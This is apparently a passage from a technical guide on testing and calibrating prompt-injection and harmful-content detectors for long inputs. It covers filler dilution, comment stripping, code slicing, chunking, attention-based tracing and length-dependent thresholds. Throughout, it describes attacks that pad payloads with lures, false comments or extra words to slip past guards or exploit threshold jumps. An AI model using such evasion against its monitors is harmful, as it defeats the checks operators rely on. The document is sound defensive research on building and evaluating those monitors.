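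A tester should therefore report how many queries the search made, how it generated attacks, and whether it had access to the classifier's scores or only its verdicts. For human attackers, the tester should also report the number of people and their experience. NIST describes a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, roughly 600 attempts per person.

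If every attempt in a test fails, the result applies only to attackers like those tested. After 6,000 independent failures, a tester can be 95% confident that similar attempts succeed less than about 0.05% of the time. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) says of 6,000 failed prompt injections that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

An attack found by search can also do worse than a fixed one. Liu and colleagues tested both against eleven defences on one benchmark, and the searched attack had a lower success rate against six of them. Against a defence called Segment, the fixed attack succeeded 53.8% of the time and the searched one 22.9%. Against PIGuard, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the searched one succeeded 26.7% of the time. A tester should run both and report the higher rate.

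Reporting the lowest of several measured detection rates makes a detector look weaker than it is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of payloads at every one of eight amounts, and the tester uses a different set of 100 payloads for each amount. The lowest of the eight measured rates will average about 74% by chance alone. The tester should use one set of payloads to find the worst amount and a fresh set to measure the detection rate there.

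## Removing or isolating text before classification

An operator can also remove added text, or separate it from the rest, before the detector scores the input. If this works, the attacker gains little by adding more. But the operator has to choose what to remove without knowing where the payload is, and may delete it or cut it in two.

### Comments and names in code

Cloudflare makes five recommendations for systems that use LLMs to screen code:

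- Remove comments before analysis.
- When a script is too long, keep working code in preference to opening boilerplate, metadata and library code.
- Replace variable names with neutral ones such as "variable1", so that a friendly name can't sway the model.
- Ask about specific abuses, such as phishing, instead of asking whether the code is abusive.
- Check safety claims in the text against what the code does.

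Cloudflare's experiment did not test removing or isolating text, but its results for scripts with no added comments show roughly what removing comments would achieve. Cloudflare calls removal "highly effective", but on these figures it would lower average detection of scripts with 1,000 comments by about 7 points, because the comments had helped the models detect the attack. For scripts with 20 comments, removal would raise detection by non-frontier model 1 and lower it for non-frontier model 2. In Thornton's test, false comments lowered detection by at most 4 points, so removing them could not have raised it by more than that.

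An operator can avoid the loss by measuring the number and repetitiveness of the comments before deleting them. The operator then sends those measurements to a volume alarm and only the code to the detector. Following Cloudflare's last recommendation also requires keeping a copy of the comments, because they contain the safety claims.

Removing comments takes little computation, but the tool has to parse the code properly. In JavaScript, two slashes start a comment, but they also appear in every full web address. A tool that treats every pair of slashes as a comment could delete the rest of a line that sends stolen data to an attacker's site. Some programs read their own source text, so a comment can occasionally hold data that the code uses.

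Prompts and documents have no real equivalent of code comments, because a language model may act on any text it reads. Removing hidden notes from a web page before screening it is safe only if the agent also reads the page without them.

### Collapsing duplicates

To collapse duplicates, a program splits the input into lines or paragraphs, keeps the first copy of each and records how many it removed. If a file has 2,000 words of code, including 200 words of payload, and 1,000 copies of a 50-word lure, the payload makes up 0.4% of the file. Removing 999 copies of the lure raises the payload's share to almost 10%.

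Collapsing repeated text should also help when the payload itself is repeated. When Chen and colleagues filled inputs with copies of one harmful passage, detection fell by 18 points as the number of copies grew. Reducing each input to a single short passage should recover most of that loss, although they did not test this.

Checking for duplicate text takes one pass and uses very little compute compared with a call to an LLM. Exact matching is also fairly safe, because the detector still receives one copy of everything. An attacker can defeat it, though, by changing a word in each copy. Looser matching catches those copies, but if a file has 100 nearly identical licence notices and one contains the payload, the program may discard that one. It should therefore keep whatever differs between the copies.

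Operators can likewise remove files that exactly match a published version of a known code library. A file that differs by even one line should stay in.

### Choosing what to keep

When an input is too long for the detector, the simplest choice is to keep only the beginning, but an attacker can then push the payload past the cutoff. Selecting the parts most likely to matter is harder but can work much better. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, tested such selection on packages from npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. The average package in their test had about 163,000 tokens, and the largest had nearly 16 million.

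Their method follows data through a program:

1. List sensitive functions. Some, such as those that read passwords stored in system settings, are sources of data. Others, such as those that run commands or send data over a network, are places where data can do harm.
2. Trace every path by which data can travel from a source to a harmful use.
3. Keep only the lines on those paths, called a slice, and give each slice to an LLM, which scores it from 0 to 1.
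4. Flag the package if its highest score is at least 0.8.

This cut the average input to 403 tokens, whereas the same model processed the full code in separate 500-token chunks. Nguyen and colleagues also tried slices based on the order in which statements run, without following the data.

| What the model read | Malicious packages caught | Flagged packages that were malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All the code, in 500-token chunks | 55.5% | 87.1% |
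| Slices based on order of execution | 60.5% | 96.0% |
| Slices based on data flow | 72.9% | 96.2% |

Data-flow slices caught more attacks than the chunks did and raised fewer false alarms, even though the model saw far less code. (The paper also reports accuracies of 87.0% for data-flow slices and 75.4% for chunks. Given the number of packages of each type, the figures in the table imply about 83% and 70%.)

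However, the table covers only packages in which the tool found at least one path. Of the 2,600 malicious packages that used a function on the list, 44% produced no slice, largely because they built or disguised their code in ways the tool could not follow. A detector that treated an empty result as a sign of safety would catch only about 41% of the 2,600. Blocking every package without a slice would raise that to about 85%, but it would also block about 68% of harmless packages. Nguyen and colleagues recommend running such packages in an isolated environment or undoing the disguise first.

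### Scoring chunks separately

Splitting the input into chunks keeps all the text, but each chunk has less filler, so a payload makes up a larger share of its chunk than of the whole input. Jorgensen and colleagues used the same idea when they split spam messages into parts.

Chen and colleagues tested chunks of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words on six guards, flagging the input if the guard flagged any chunk. In the version they recommend, the guard first classifies the whole input, and if it flags the input, that decision is final. Otherwise, a table gives the chunk size that worked best for that guard on inputs of similar length, with separate entries for prompts and responses. For some entries, the best choice is not to split the input.

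Their chunks do not overlap, so a boundary can fall inside the payload. For a payload of *m* words at a random position and chunks of *W* words, where *m* is no larger than *W*, the chance of this is

(*m* − 1) / *W*.

Dividing text into 128-word chunks has a 77% chance of splitting a 100-word payload, compared with 19% for 512-word chunks. A split often doesn't harm detection, since at least half of the payload stays together, but it can separate an instruction from the words that make it dangerous.

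Overlapping the chunks keeps short payloads from being split. If chunks are *W* words long and a new one starts every *s* words, every payload of up to *W* − *s* + 1 words appears whole in at least one chunk. With 256-word chunks starting every 128 words, this covers payloads of up to 129 words, but the guard has to read about twice as much text. Overlap doesn't help if an attacker spreads the payload across a long document so that each part looks harmless. Reading the whole input first gives the guard some chance of catching such an attack.

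Splitting a document into chunks can also make harmless text look more harmful. A paragraph that quotes a threat may be clearly harmless in a news article but not by itself.

### Sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the input intact and changes how the guard reads it. In the attention heads that most reliably pick out the payload, they divide the relevance scores by a number τ below 1 before the model turns them into attention weights:

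weight of token *j* = exp(*q*ⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(*q*ᵢ / τ)

Lowering the attention temperature τ exaggerates existing differences between token scores. If one payload token scores 2 points higher than each of 1,000 filler tokens, it gets 0.7% of the attention at the usual τ of 1, 5% at 0.5, and 44% at 0.3.

Sharpening works even when the payload's location is unknown, and it cannot cut the payload in two. But if an attention head gives its highest scores to harmless text, sharpening draws attention away from the payload. Sharpening also requires access to the guard's internal computations, which rules out guards available only as an online service, whereas chunking works with any guard.

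### Gains, cost and false alarms

On average, chunking raised performance by 21.8 points and sharpening raised it by 12.6. These averages combine F1 scores from three test sets with detection rates from two that contain only attacks. F1 balances the detection rate against the fraction of flagged inputs that are harmful.

| Test set | Measure | Original guards | Chunks | Sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
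| Harmful passages in Wikipedia text | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Jailbreaks with many harmful examples | Detection rate | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Harmful requests in generated filler | Detection rate | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Padded responses from a general safety test | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Padded responses from a test of reasoning models | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Average | | 61.8 | 83.6 | 74.3 |

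The gains from chunking varied greatly between guards. Two versions of NemotronGuard improved by about 40 points each. Qwen3Guard improved by less than 2 points and PolyGuard not at all, but both were already among the better guards on long inputs. YuFeng-XGuard gained 23 points, mostly because of one test set where the harmful examples in the prompt had caused it to give invalid answers 88% of the time. Chunking fixed the invalid answers, which had little to do with dilution.

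Chunking gives most of its benefit even without the table of chunk sizes. A single fixed setting brought the average to 82.2, compared with 83.6 for the full method. The exact size also mattered little on Wikipedia inputs of 32,768 words, where every chunk size gave an F1 between 76 and 78, compared with 40 without chunks and 56 with the best sharpening setting. At 256 words, chunking slightly lowered F1, so short inputs are better left whole.

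Chunking multiplied the number of tokens the guards processed by 1.44 at 256 words and by 2.94 at 32,768 words. Sharpening multiplied it by 1.48 and 1.76, respectively.

Both methods also flagged more harmless text. On the Wikipedia inputs, the false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunks and to 21.9% with sharpening. Using more chunks raises the rate further. The reported scores imply that detection rose from about 53% with the original guards to about 84% with chunks and 71% with sharpening.

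Part of that improvement comes from flagging more inputs of every kind. If scores are normally distributed, as assumed earlier for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the original guards could reach about 69% detection by lowering their thresholds until they also flagged 29.4% of harmless inputs. Chunking would then account for about 15 of the 30 points gained. By the same calculation, sharpening would account for about 10 of its 18 points. These figures are rough because they treat the average of six guards as a single guard.

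For the padded responses, however, chunking raised the false positive rate from 26.3% to 31.5% in one set and lowered it slightly in the other, while sharpening lowered it in both. Invalid answers count as false alarms on harmless text, and a second reading cannot overturn an "unsafe" verdict from the first. The reductions therefore presumably occurred because some guards gave an invalid answer on the first reading and a valid one on the second.

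Chunking cannot help a detector that does not recognise the payload. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested prompt-injection detectors on long documents. They split the text for detectors with short input limits and counted any flagged segment as a detection. One detector, PIGuard, raised no false alarms on two sets of long documents but missed every attack.

### Tracing an agent's action to its source

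The action an AI agent is about to take can also help the operator identify which text matters. If an agent reads 50 emails and then tries to send money, the operator can look for the passage that led to the payment. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a detector based on this idea in *AgentWatcher*.

The detector first runs a language model once over the user's task, all the outside text the agent has read, and the proposed action. For each token of outside text, it measures the attention from the action's tokens to that token, averaged over every head and layer. It then finds the ten-token stretch with the highest average and keeps it along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three separate 210-token passages.

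A second model, the monitor, reads only these passages, a short description of the task and the action. It also receives ten rules about what counts as a prompt injection, such as text that diverts the agent from the user's task or asks for secrets. For agents that use tools, more rules list exceptions. For example, if the user asked the agent to act on an email from Alice, instructions in that email are not an attack. The monitor gives a brief reason, answers yes or no, and quotes any injection it finds.

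A 30-token injection makes up 0.3% of a 10,000-token report but almost 5% of the three passages, if one of them contains it. Centring each passage on a peak of attention also makes the injection less likely to be cut in two. Wang and colleagues found that methods that divide the text at fixed points gave less consistent results, which they attribute to such cuts.

The selection can still miss a payload spread over more than three places, or one that affects the agent's later actions but not the current one. Wang and colleagues suggest searching only the most recent outside text to save computation in long sessions, but this would also miss an instruction planted earlier. Each check takes 8.2 seconds, so they recommend running it only before risky actions, such as executing commands or using passwords.

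The selection also does not remove lures placed right beside the payload, because they fall within the same passage. Wang and colleagues tested four such lures, including a false definition of prompt injection, on a code-completion task. With the defence, between 3% and 9% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 21% to 28% without a defence. Two automated searches for better wording succeeded 6% and 8% of the time.

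*PISanitizer*, by Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses attention to delete suspected instructions before the text reaches the main model. It prompts a separate model to follow any instruction in the document, has it generate one token, and removes the passage that received the most attention if that attention exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times, since an attacker may plant several copies. With three copies in each document, it cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 4%. It took about 1.8 seconds to process a text of several thousand tokens, and it removed less than one token on average from documents that contained no attack. PromptLocate, which instead classifies many segments of the text, also stopped nearly all attacks. But it took over ten minutes per document and deleted so much clean text that accuracy on one retrieval task fell from 100% to 27%.

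### Misses and false alarms on long documents

Wang and colleagues also compared detectors on long documents, including government reports that a model had to summarise. They inserted instructions either alone or with phrases meant to make the model obey. In the table, usefulness is the quality of the summaries when there is no attack.

| Defence | Usefulness on clean reports | Direct injections that succeeded | Combined attacks that succeeded |
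|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| PromptArmor | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| PromptGuard | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| PIGuard | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| DataSentinel | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| AgentWatcher | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

PromptGuard was no better than having no defence against direct injections. DataSentinel stopped most of them but made the system nearly useless. Assuming a blocked report scores zero for usefulness, DataSentinel blocked about 77% of clean reports and 86% of those with a direct injection, so it barely distinguished between them. Geng and colleagues found the same two failures on government reports. PromptGuard missed 93% of attacks and flagged no clean reports, while DataSentinel flagged every report, whether or not it contained an attack.

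AgentWatcher had the best results, and its improvement on these reports came from the monitor and its rules rather than from selecting passages. When Wang and colleagues gave the monitor the whole report instead of three passages, the attack success rates were the same, at 0.06 and 0.00. Selecting passages did reduce the success of direct injections by 2 to 7 points on four of the other five sets of documents. Most of these documents are under 20,000 tokens, so selection might matter more in longer ones.

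Long inputs cause misses when filler dilutes the evidence that a detector looks for. They can also cause false alarms in detectors that test whether a document disrupts a model, because length alone can be disruptive. DataSentinel gives a language model an instruction with a known answer, followed by the document. If the model fails to give that answer, DataSentinel flags the document, on the assumption that something in it diverted the model. But a long harmless document can also make a model fail to follow the instruction. AttentionTracker, which checks whether a model's attention has moved away from its task, has a similar weakness.

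The results of Zou and colleagues fit this explanation. On four sets of short texts, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean inputs and AttentionTracker flagged none. On two sets of long documents, both flagged 98% to 100% of clean inputs. PromptGuard behaved differently than in the other two studies, missing no attacks on the long documents but flagging about a third of the clean ones. Zou and colleagues used different attacks and put three copies of the injection in each document, so PromptGuard's tendency to miss attacks on long inputs may depend on the attack and on how the tester splits the text.

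A classifier can also detect attacks in long inputs without shortening them. Zou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal state, using examples of up to 10,000 words. It processed the long documents whole, taking about 0.03 seconds per input, and flagged at most 2% of the clean ones and missed at most 2% of the attacks. The test used three copies of each injection, which may have made it easier than detecting a real attack.

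## Setting thresholds for inputs of different lengths

Checking a long input piece by piece helps a detector find a hidden payload, but each extra piece of harmless text is another chance for a false alarm. A threshold that suits emails may therefore flag most long reports.

### False positives over many windows

Suppose a detector flags an input if any of its windows scores above the threshold, and each harmless window does so with probability *p*. If an input has *N* independent windows, its false positive rate follows the same formula as repeated attacks:

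1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

To keep that rate at a chosen level α, each window must stay below the threshold with probability (1 − α)^(1/*N*), so

*p* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*),

which is close to α/*N* when α is small.

| Windows | False positive rate if each window's rate is 0.1% | Per-window rate that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001% |

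A stricter threshold detects somewhat less adversarial text, which is why using the maximum score in the earlier worked model detected a lone payload window less often as the input grew.

In practice, windows are rarely independent. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* scores 15-word windows that start every five words, so neighbouring windows share ten words and one suspicious phrase can trigger several of them. False alarms therefore cluster in the same documents, and fewer documents contain one than the formula predicts. The table shows the detector's false positive rate on harmless email text at a fixed threshold. The last column gives the rate extrapolated from the 20-word documents as if all windows were independent.

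| Words | Windows | Measured false positive rate | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | – |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 80% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | Over 99.9% |

Windows on the same topic are also related, even when they don't overlap. An operator who relied on the formula would usually set the threshold too high and miss attacks unnecessarily, so measuring the rate on whole documents is better.

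Setting a suitable threshold for each length solved most of this detector's problem. At 2,000 words, with the threshold just high enough to flag none of the 500 harmless documents, the detector still caught 96.8% of the documents containing an injection. This result is somewhat optimistic because the threshold was chosen using the same documents, and zero false alarms in 500 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.6%.

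The researchers also set a threshold to flag about 5% of harmless Enron emails (typically 200 words) and applied it to other text. It flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles (typically 979 words) and 84% of government reports (typically 6,690 words), which they attribute to longer texts having more windows. But it also flagged 17.7% of web pages (typically only 212 words), compared with 5.8% of the Enron emails. A minority of very long pages could explain part of that gap. The type of text probably matters too, since web pages still triggered more false alarms than the emails (6.3% against 3.6%) when the researchers cut every text to 100 words and recalibrated the threshold.

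### Averages fail in the other direction

A detector that averages over tokens has the opposite problem. Chance variation in an average shrinks as the text gets longer, so a threshold set on long inputs is too low for short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the false positive rate at length *n* for a threshold set at length *n*₀:

1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the number of standard deviations that gives the intended rate, or 2.33 for 1%. A 1% threshold set at 200 tokens flags 5% of harmless texts at 100 tokens and 12% at 50. At 400 tokens it flags only 0.05%, so it is stricter than necessary and will miss attacks that a 1% threshold for that length would catch.

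The formula assumes that the average score of harmless text is the same at every length, which is not always true. Janga and Zhan tested detectors of AI-written text, using thresholds meant to flag 5% of 200-token human passages. At the same thresholds, the detector Binoculars flagged 29.4% of ten-token human passages. A detector based on the probability a language model assigns to the text flagged 1.0%, because human text scored much lower at that length.

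The same problem occurs with time series. Choi, Kim and Dubrawski (2026), in *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control*, monitored them in windows of mixed lengths. A single threshold gave too many false alarms at some lengths and too few at others, while separate thresholds restored the intended false-alarm rate.

### Calibrating on harmless inputs

An operator can set thresholds without knowing how a detector combines its scores:

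1. Collect harmless inputs from the traffic that the detector will screen, covering every length it accepts.
2. Choose a false positive budget, the largest false positive rate that the service can tolerate.
3. Group the inputs by length and set a threshold for each group, or fit a threshold that changes smoothly with length.
4. Check the false positive rate on fresh harmless inputs.
5. Run the full test grid of payloads, lures and filler at these thresholds, and find the lowest detection rate.
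6. Repeat the process when the traffic or the detector changes.

For the third step, the operator can rank the harmless scores. With 9,999 harmless inputs in a group and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new harmless input from the same traffic is equally likely to take any of 10,000 places in the ranking, and only the top ten are above the threshold. For *m* inputs and a budget of α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(*m* + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest score.

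Statisticians call this conformal calibration. It does not assume that scores follow a normal curve, which matters because false positives come from the extreme end of the distribution. When Janga and Zhan instead fitted normal curves to Binoculars scores and aimed for a 5% false positive rate, the actual rate was between 1.1% and 3.2%.

The ranking method gives the intended rate on average, but a threshold set from any one sample can give a higher or lower rate. With 9,999 inputs and a 0.1% budget, the true rate will usually be between about 0.05% and 0.17%. With 999 inputs, the threshold is the highest score, and the true rate could be from 0.003% to 0.37%.

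A few inputs therefore determine the threshold. If ten of the 9,999 inputs labelled harmless are actually attacks and score higher than the rest, the threshold rises to the attacks' scores. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes how easily such mislabelling can happen. The researchers initially labelled a tool's output as an attack only if it contained the injected text word for word. But the software had changed the line breaks in longer injections, so they labelled every output with one type of attack as harmless.

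Tied scores can also make a target false positive rate impossible to reach. In one test of the detector from *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, 4.5% of the harmless tool outputs scored at least 0.9999, so no threshold could produce a 1% false positive rate. The calibration rule instead gave a much stricter threshold with a false positive rate of 0.10%, and attacks on an AI agent succeeded 25.8% of the time. With an allowed false positive rate of 5%, attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time. Recording raw scores before the software converts them to probabilities may help separate such ties.

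### Verifying a rate of 0.1%

If a detector flags none of *n* independent harmless inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 inputs with no false alarms. However, a detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half that limit, would fail this test about 78% of the time.

A larger test can allow a few:

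| Harmless inputs | False alarms allowed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 7,800 | 3 | 45% |
| 19,500 | 12 | 81% |

In each row, a detector with a true rate of 0.1% or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing. The numbers apply to each length group separately. The inputs must be independent, so 100 pieces cut from one long report do not count as 100 inputs.

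Few services have 19,500 harmless documents in each length group. They can allow a higher false positive rate in groups that receive few inputs, though, because the overall rate is an average weighted by traffic. Suppose 90% of inputs are short, 9% are medium and 1% are long. False positive rates of 0.05%, 0.2% and 1% in the three groups give an overall rate of 0.073%. But someone who sends only long, harmless documents will have about one in 100 flagged.

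### Groups and their boundaries

In *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) set a separate threshold for each length interval when detecting AI-written text. Longer texts tended to score higher on their detectors, so a single threshold missed many short machine-written texts. Separate thresholds kept false positives within the allowed rate and improved detection.

Narrower length groups let each threshold fit its texts more closely, but leave fewer texts for calibration. Zhu and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 human-written texts from each dataset. Spread evenly over ten groups, that would leave 500 in each, but a 0.1% limit on false positives requires at least 999 per group. With wider groups, the false-positive rate can vary greatly with length inside a group. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for passages of 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of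 human passages at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100, against a target of 5%.

Length groups that double, such as 500 to 1,000 words and 1,000 to 2,000 words, suit a detector that takes the maximum over windows. The number of windows then varies by a factor of about two within a group, so the false positive rate should vary by no more than roughly the same factor.

The type of text can matter more than its length. At 50 tokens, a threshold that Janga and Zhan set on a mixture of sources flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news articles. As with volume alarms, each type of text should therefore have its own threshold if there is enough data to set one.

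Grouping inputs by length also creates jumps in the threshold that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 for inputs of up to 1,000 words and 0.90 for longer ones. A 1,000-word attack that scores 0.85 is flagged, but adding one neutral word may get it through. The operator can avoid the jump by interpolating between the two thresholds. If the threshold is 0.80 at 500 words and 0.90 at 2,000, it would be 0.85 at 1,000, because 1,000 is halfway between 500 and 2,000 on a logarithmic scale.

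Another option is to calibrate each input against the harmless inputs closest to it in length. Janga and Zhan describe this method but did not test it. They point out that it loses the formal guarantee because the calibration inputs depend on the input being judged.

Smoothing removes the sudden jump, but an attacker can still add text to reach a more lenient threshold. The test grid therefore has to apply the threshold for the padded length, not the original payload length. If detection at some length is unacceptably low even with the right threshold, Janga and Zhan recommend that the detector give no verdict there. They were judging authorship, where withholding a verdict protects writers from false accusations. A security system should instead send such inputs to another check, because letting them through would give attackers a length to aim for.

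### When attacks are rare

The right budget depends on how many flags will be correct. If a fraction π of inputs are attacks, the detection rate is *d* and the false positive rate is *f*, then the fraction of flags that are correct is

π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*].

The table is for a hypothetical service that receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks. It uses the detection rates that Jacob and colleagues measured for their prompt-injection detector at four false positive rates.

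| False positive rate | Detection rate | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

Even at the strictest setting, more than nine in ten flags are wrong, and the detector misses over half of the attacks. The reported detection rates are probably a little too high, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same data they used to measure detection. They recommend that others use separate validation data.

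Overall measures of accuracy can hide such differences. PromptGuard had a higher AUROC than another detector, InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at a 1% false positive rate InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and PromptGuard 12.8%. PromptGuard caught more at 0.1%, and InjecGuard caught more at 0.05%. A tester should compare detectors at the false positive rate the operator intends to use.

The threshold needed for a low false positive rate can also be far from the default. Lowering PromptGuard's rate from 2.9% to 1.0% required raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988.

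### Weighing misses against false alarms

Instead of fixing a false positive rate in advance, an operator can give each type of error a weight and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about cybersecurity. With one test set of each type, the weighted error is

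(50 × ordinary false positives + 5 × misses + 2 × security false positives) / 57.

Suppose one threshold gives error rates of 0.5%, 10% and 10%, and a stricter one gives 0.1%, 20% and 5%, where the first rate in each set is the share of ordinary traffic flagged. The weighted errors are 1.67% and 2.02%, so the first threshold is better by this measure, even though it flags five times as much ordinary traffic.

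The weights make one percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic count as much as ten points of missed attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, then in every 100,000 inputs, ten points of misses is one missed attack and one point of false positives is about 1,000 false alarms. At that attack rate, the weights make one missed attack as bad as 1,000 false alarms. An operator can instead decide first how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack, then calculate the weights from that.

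The weight given to misses has a large effect. Kramár and colleagues originally used a weight of 1, and their selected probe missed 16.71% of short attacks and flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts. With a weight of 5, it missed 8.58% and flagged 0.7%.

### Two thresholds and a larger model

A cascade applies two thresholds to the scores of a detector that uses little compute. It passes inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a larger model.

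Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for combining their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash by starting with a system that sent every input to Flash. They then used the probe alone to classify more and more of the lowest- and highest-scoring inputs, each time taking the step that added the least error per Flash call saved.

Alone, the probe had a weighted test error of 2.64% and Flash had 2.04%. A cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error ranges overlap, so it may not be more accurate. The paper gives the share of inputs that the most accurate cascade sends to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as sending everything, so the cascade that costs a fiftieth as much presumably sends only about 2%.

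The range of scores treated as uncertain has to suit the proportion of attacks in the traffic. McKenzie and colleagues sent a larger model the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median. This worked in their tests, where half of the conversations were high-stakes. In live traffic with one attack in 10,000 inputs, the median input is harmless, so the same method would send the larger model inputs that are clearly harmless.

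The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, too few for it to be used alone. It did much better at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are acceptable in a first stage.

Both thresholds in a cascade should depend on input length. If they do not, a detector that takes the maximum score will send a large share of long harmless inputs to the larger model. A detector that averages scores will let padded attacks fall below the lower threshold, so they never reach the larger model.

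### Adding a volume alarm

If the system blocks an input when either the main detector or a volume alarm flags it, the combined false positive rate is

*f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁₂,

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two separate rates and *f*₁₂ is the share of harmless inputs that both flag. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the total is between 0.1% and 0.15%, depending on the overlap. To stay within a budget of 0.1% in every case, the operator could give the main detector 0.07% and the alarm 0.03%.

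If the alarm sends inputs for review instead of blocking them, a harmless input is blocked only when the reviewer makes a mistake. In the earlier two-stage example, this happened to about 0.1% of harmless traffic.

The alarm also limits how much text the main detector has to handle. In LongGuard, for example, PolyGuard's detection rate stayed high up to 4,096 words, where it was 87%, and then dropped. If an operator can send longer inputs to a separate check, the main detector avoids that drop. A limit on length also caps the number of windows, so the main detector can use a lower threshold.

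Even if the alarm misses some attacks, it can change which amount of adversarial text is hardest to detect. Suppose the main detector catches 70% of attacks with 1,000 words of lures and 40% with 5,000, while the alarm catches 30% and 99%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 79% and 99.4%. The combined system is therefore weakest at 1,000 words, while a test of the main detector alone would have pointed to 5,000. The tester should run the grid on the whole system, find the lowest detection rate, and test more amounts around that point.

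### When traffic changes

A threshold is valid only for inputs like those used to set it. Jacob and colleagues trained one version of their detector without chatbot conversations and set its threshold to flag 0.05% of harmless inputs from applications. It flagged 0.32% of harmless conversations, over six times the intended rate. A version trained on both kinds of text flagged 0.06%.

Operators can watch for such changes without labelling every input. When attacks are rare, nearly all flags are false, so the share of traffic flagged is close to the false positive rate. In the example with 100 attacks in a million inputs and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags 0.107% of traffic. At that rate, a length group with 20,000 inputs a week would produce about 21 flags on average, and the weekly count would usually fall between 12 and 30.

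A week with 45 flags could mean that customers have started sending a new kind of document, or that someone is attacking the service. The operator should read a sample of the flagged inputs before recalibrating, because resetting the threshold on unlabelled traffic during an attack would raise it and let the attack through.
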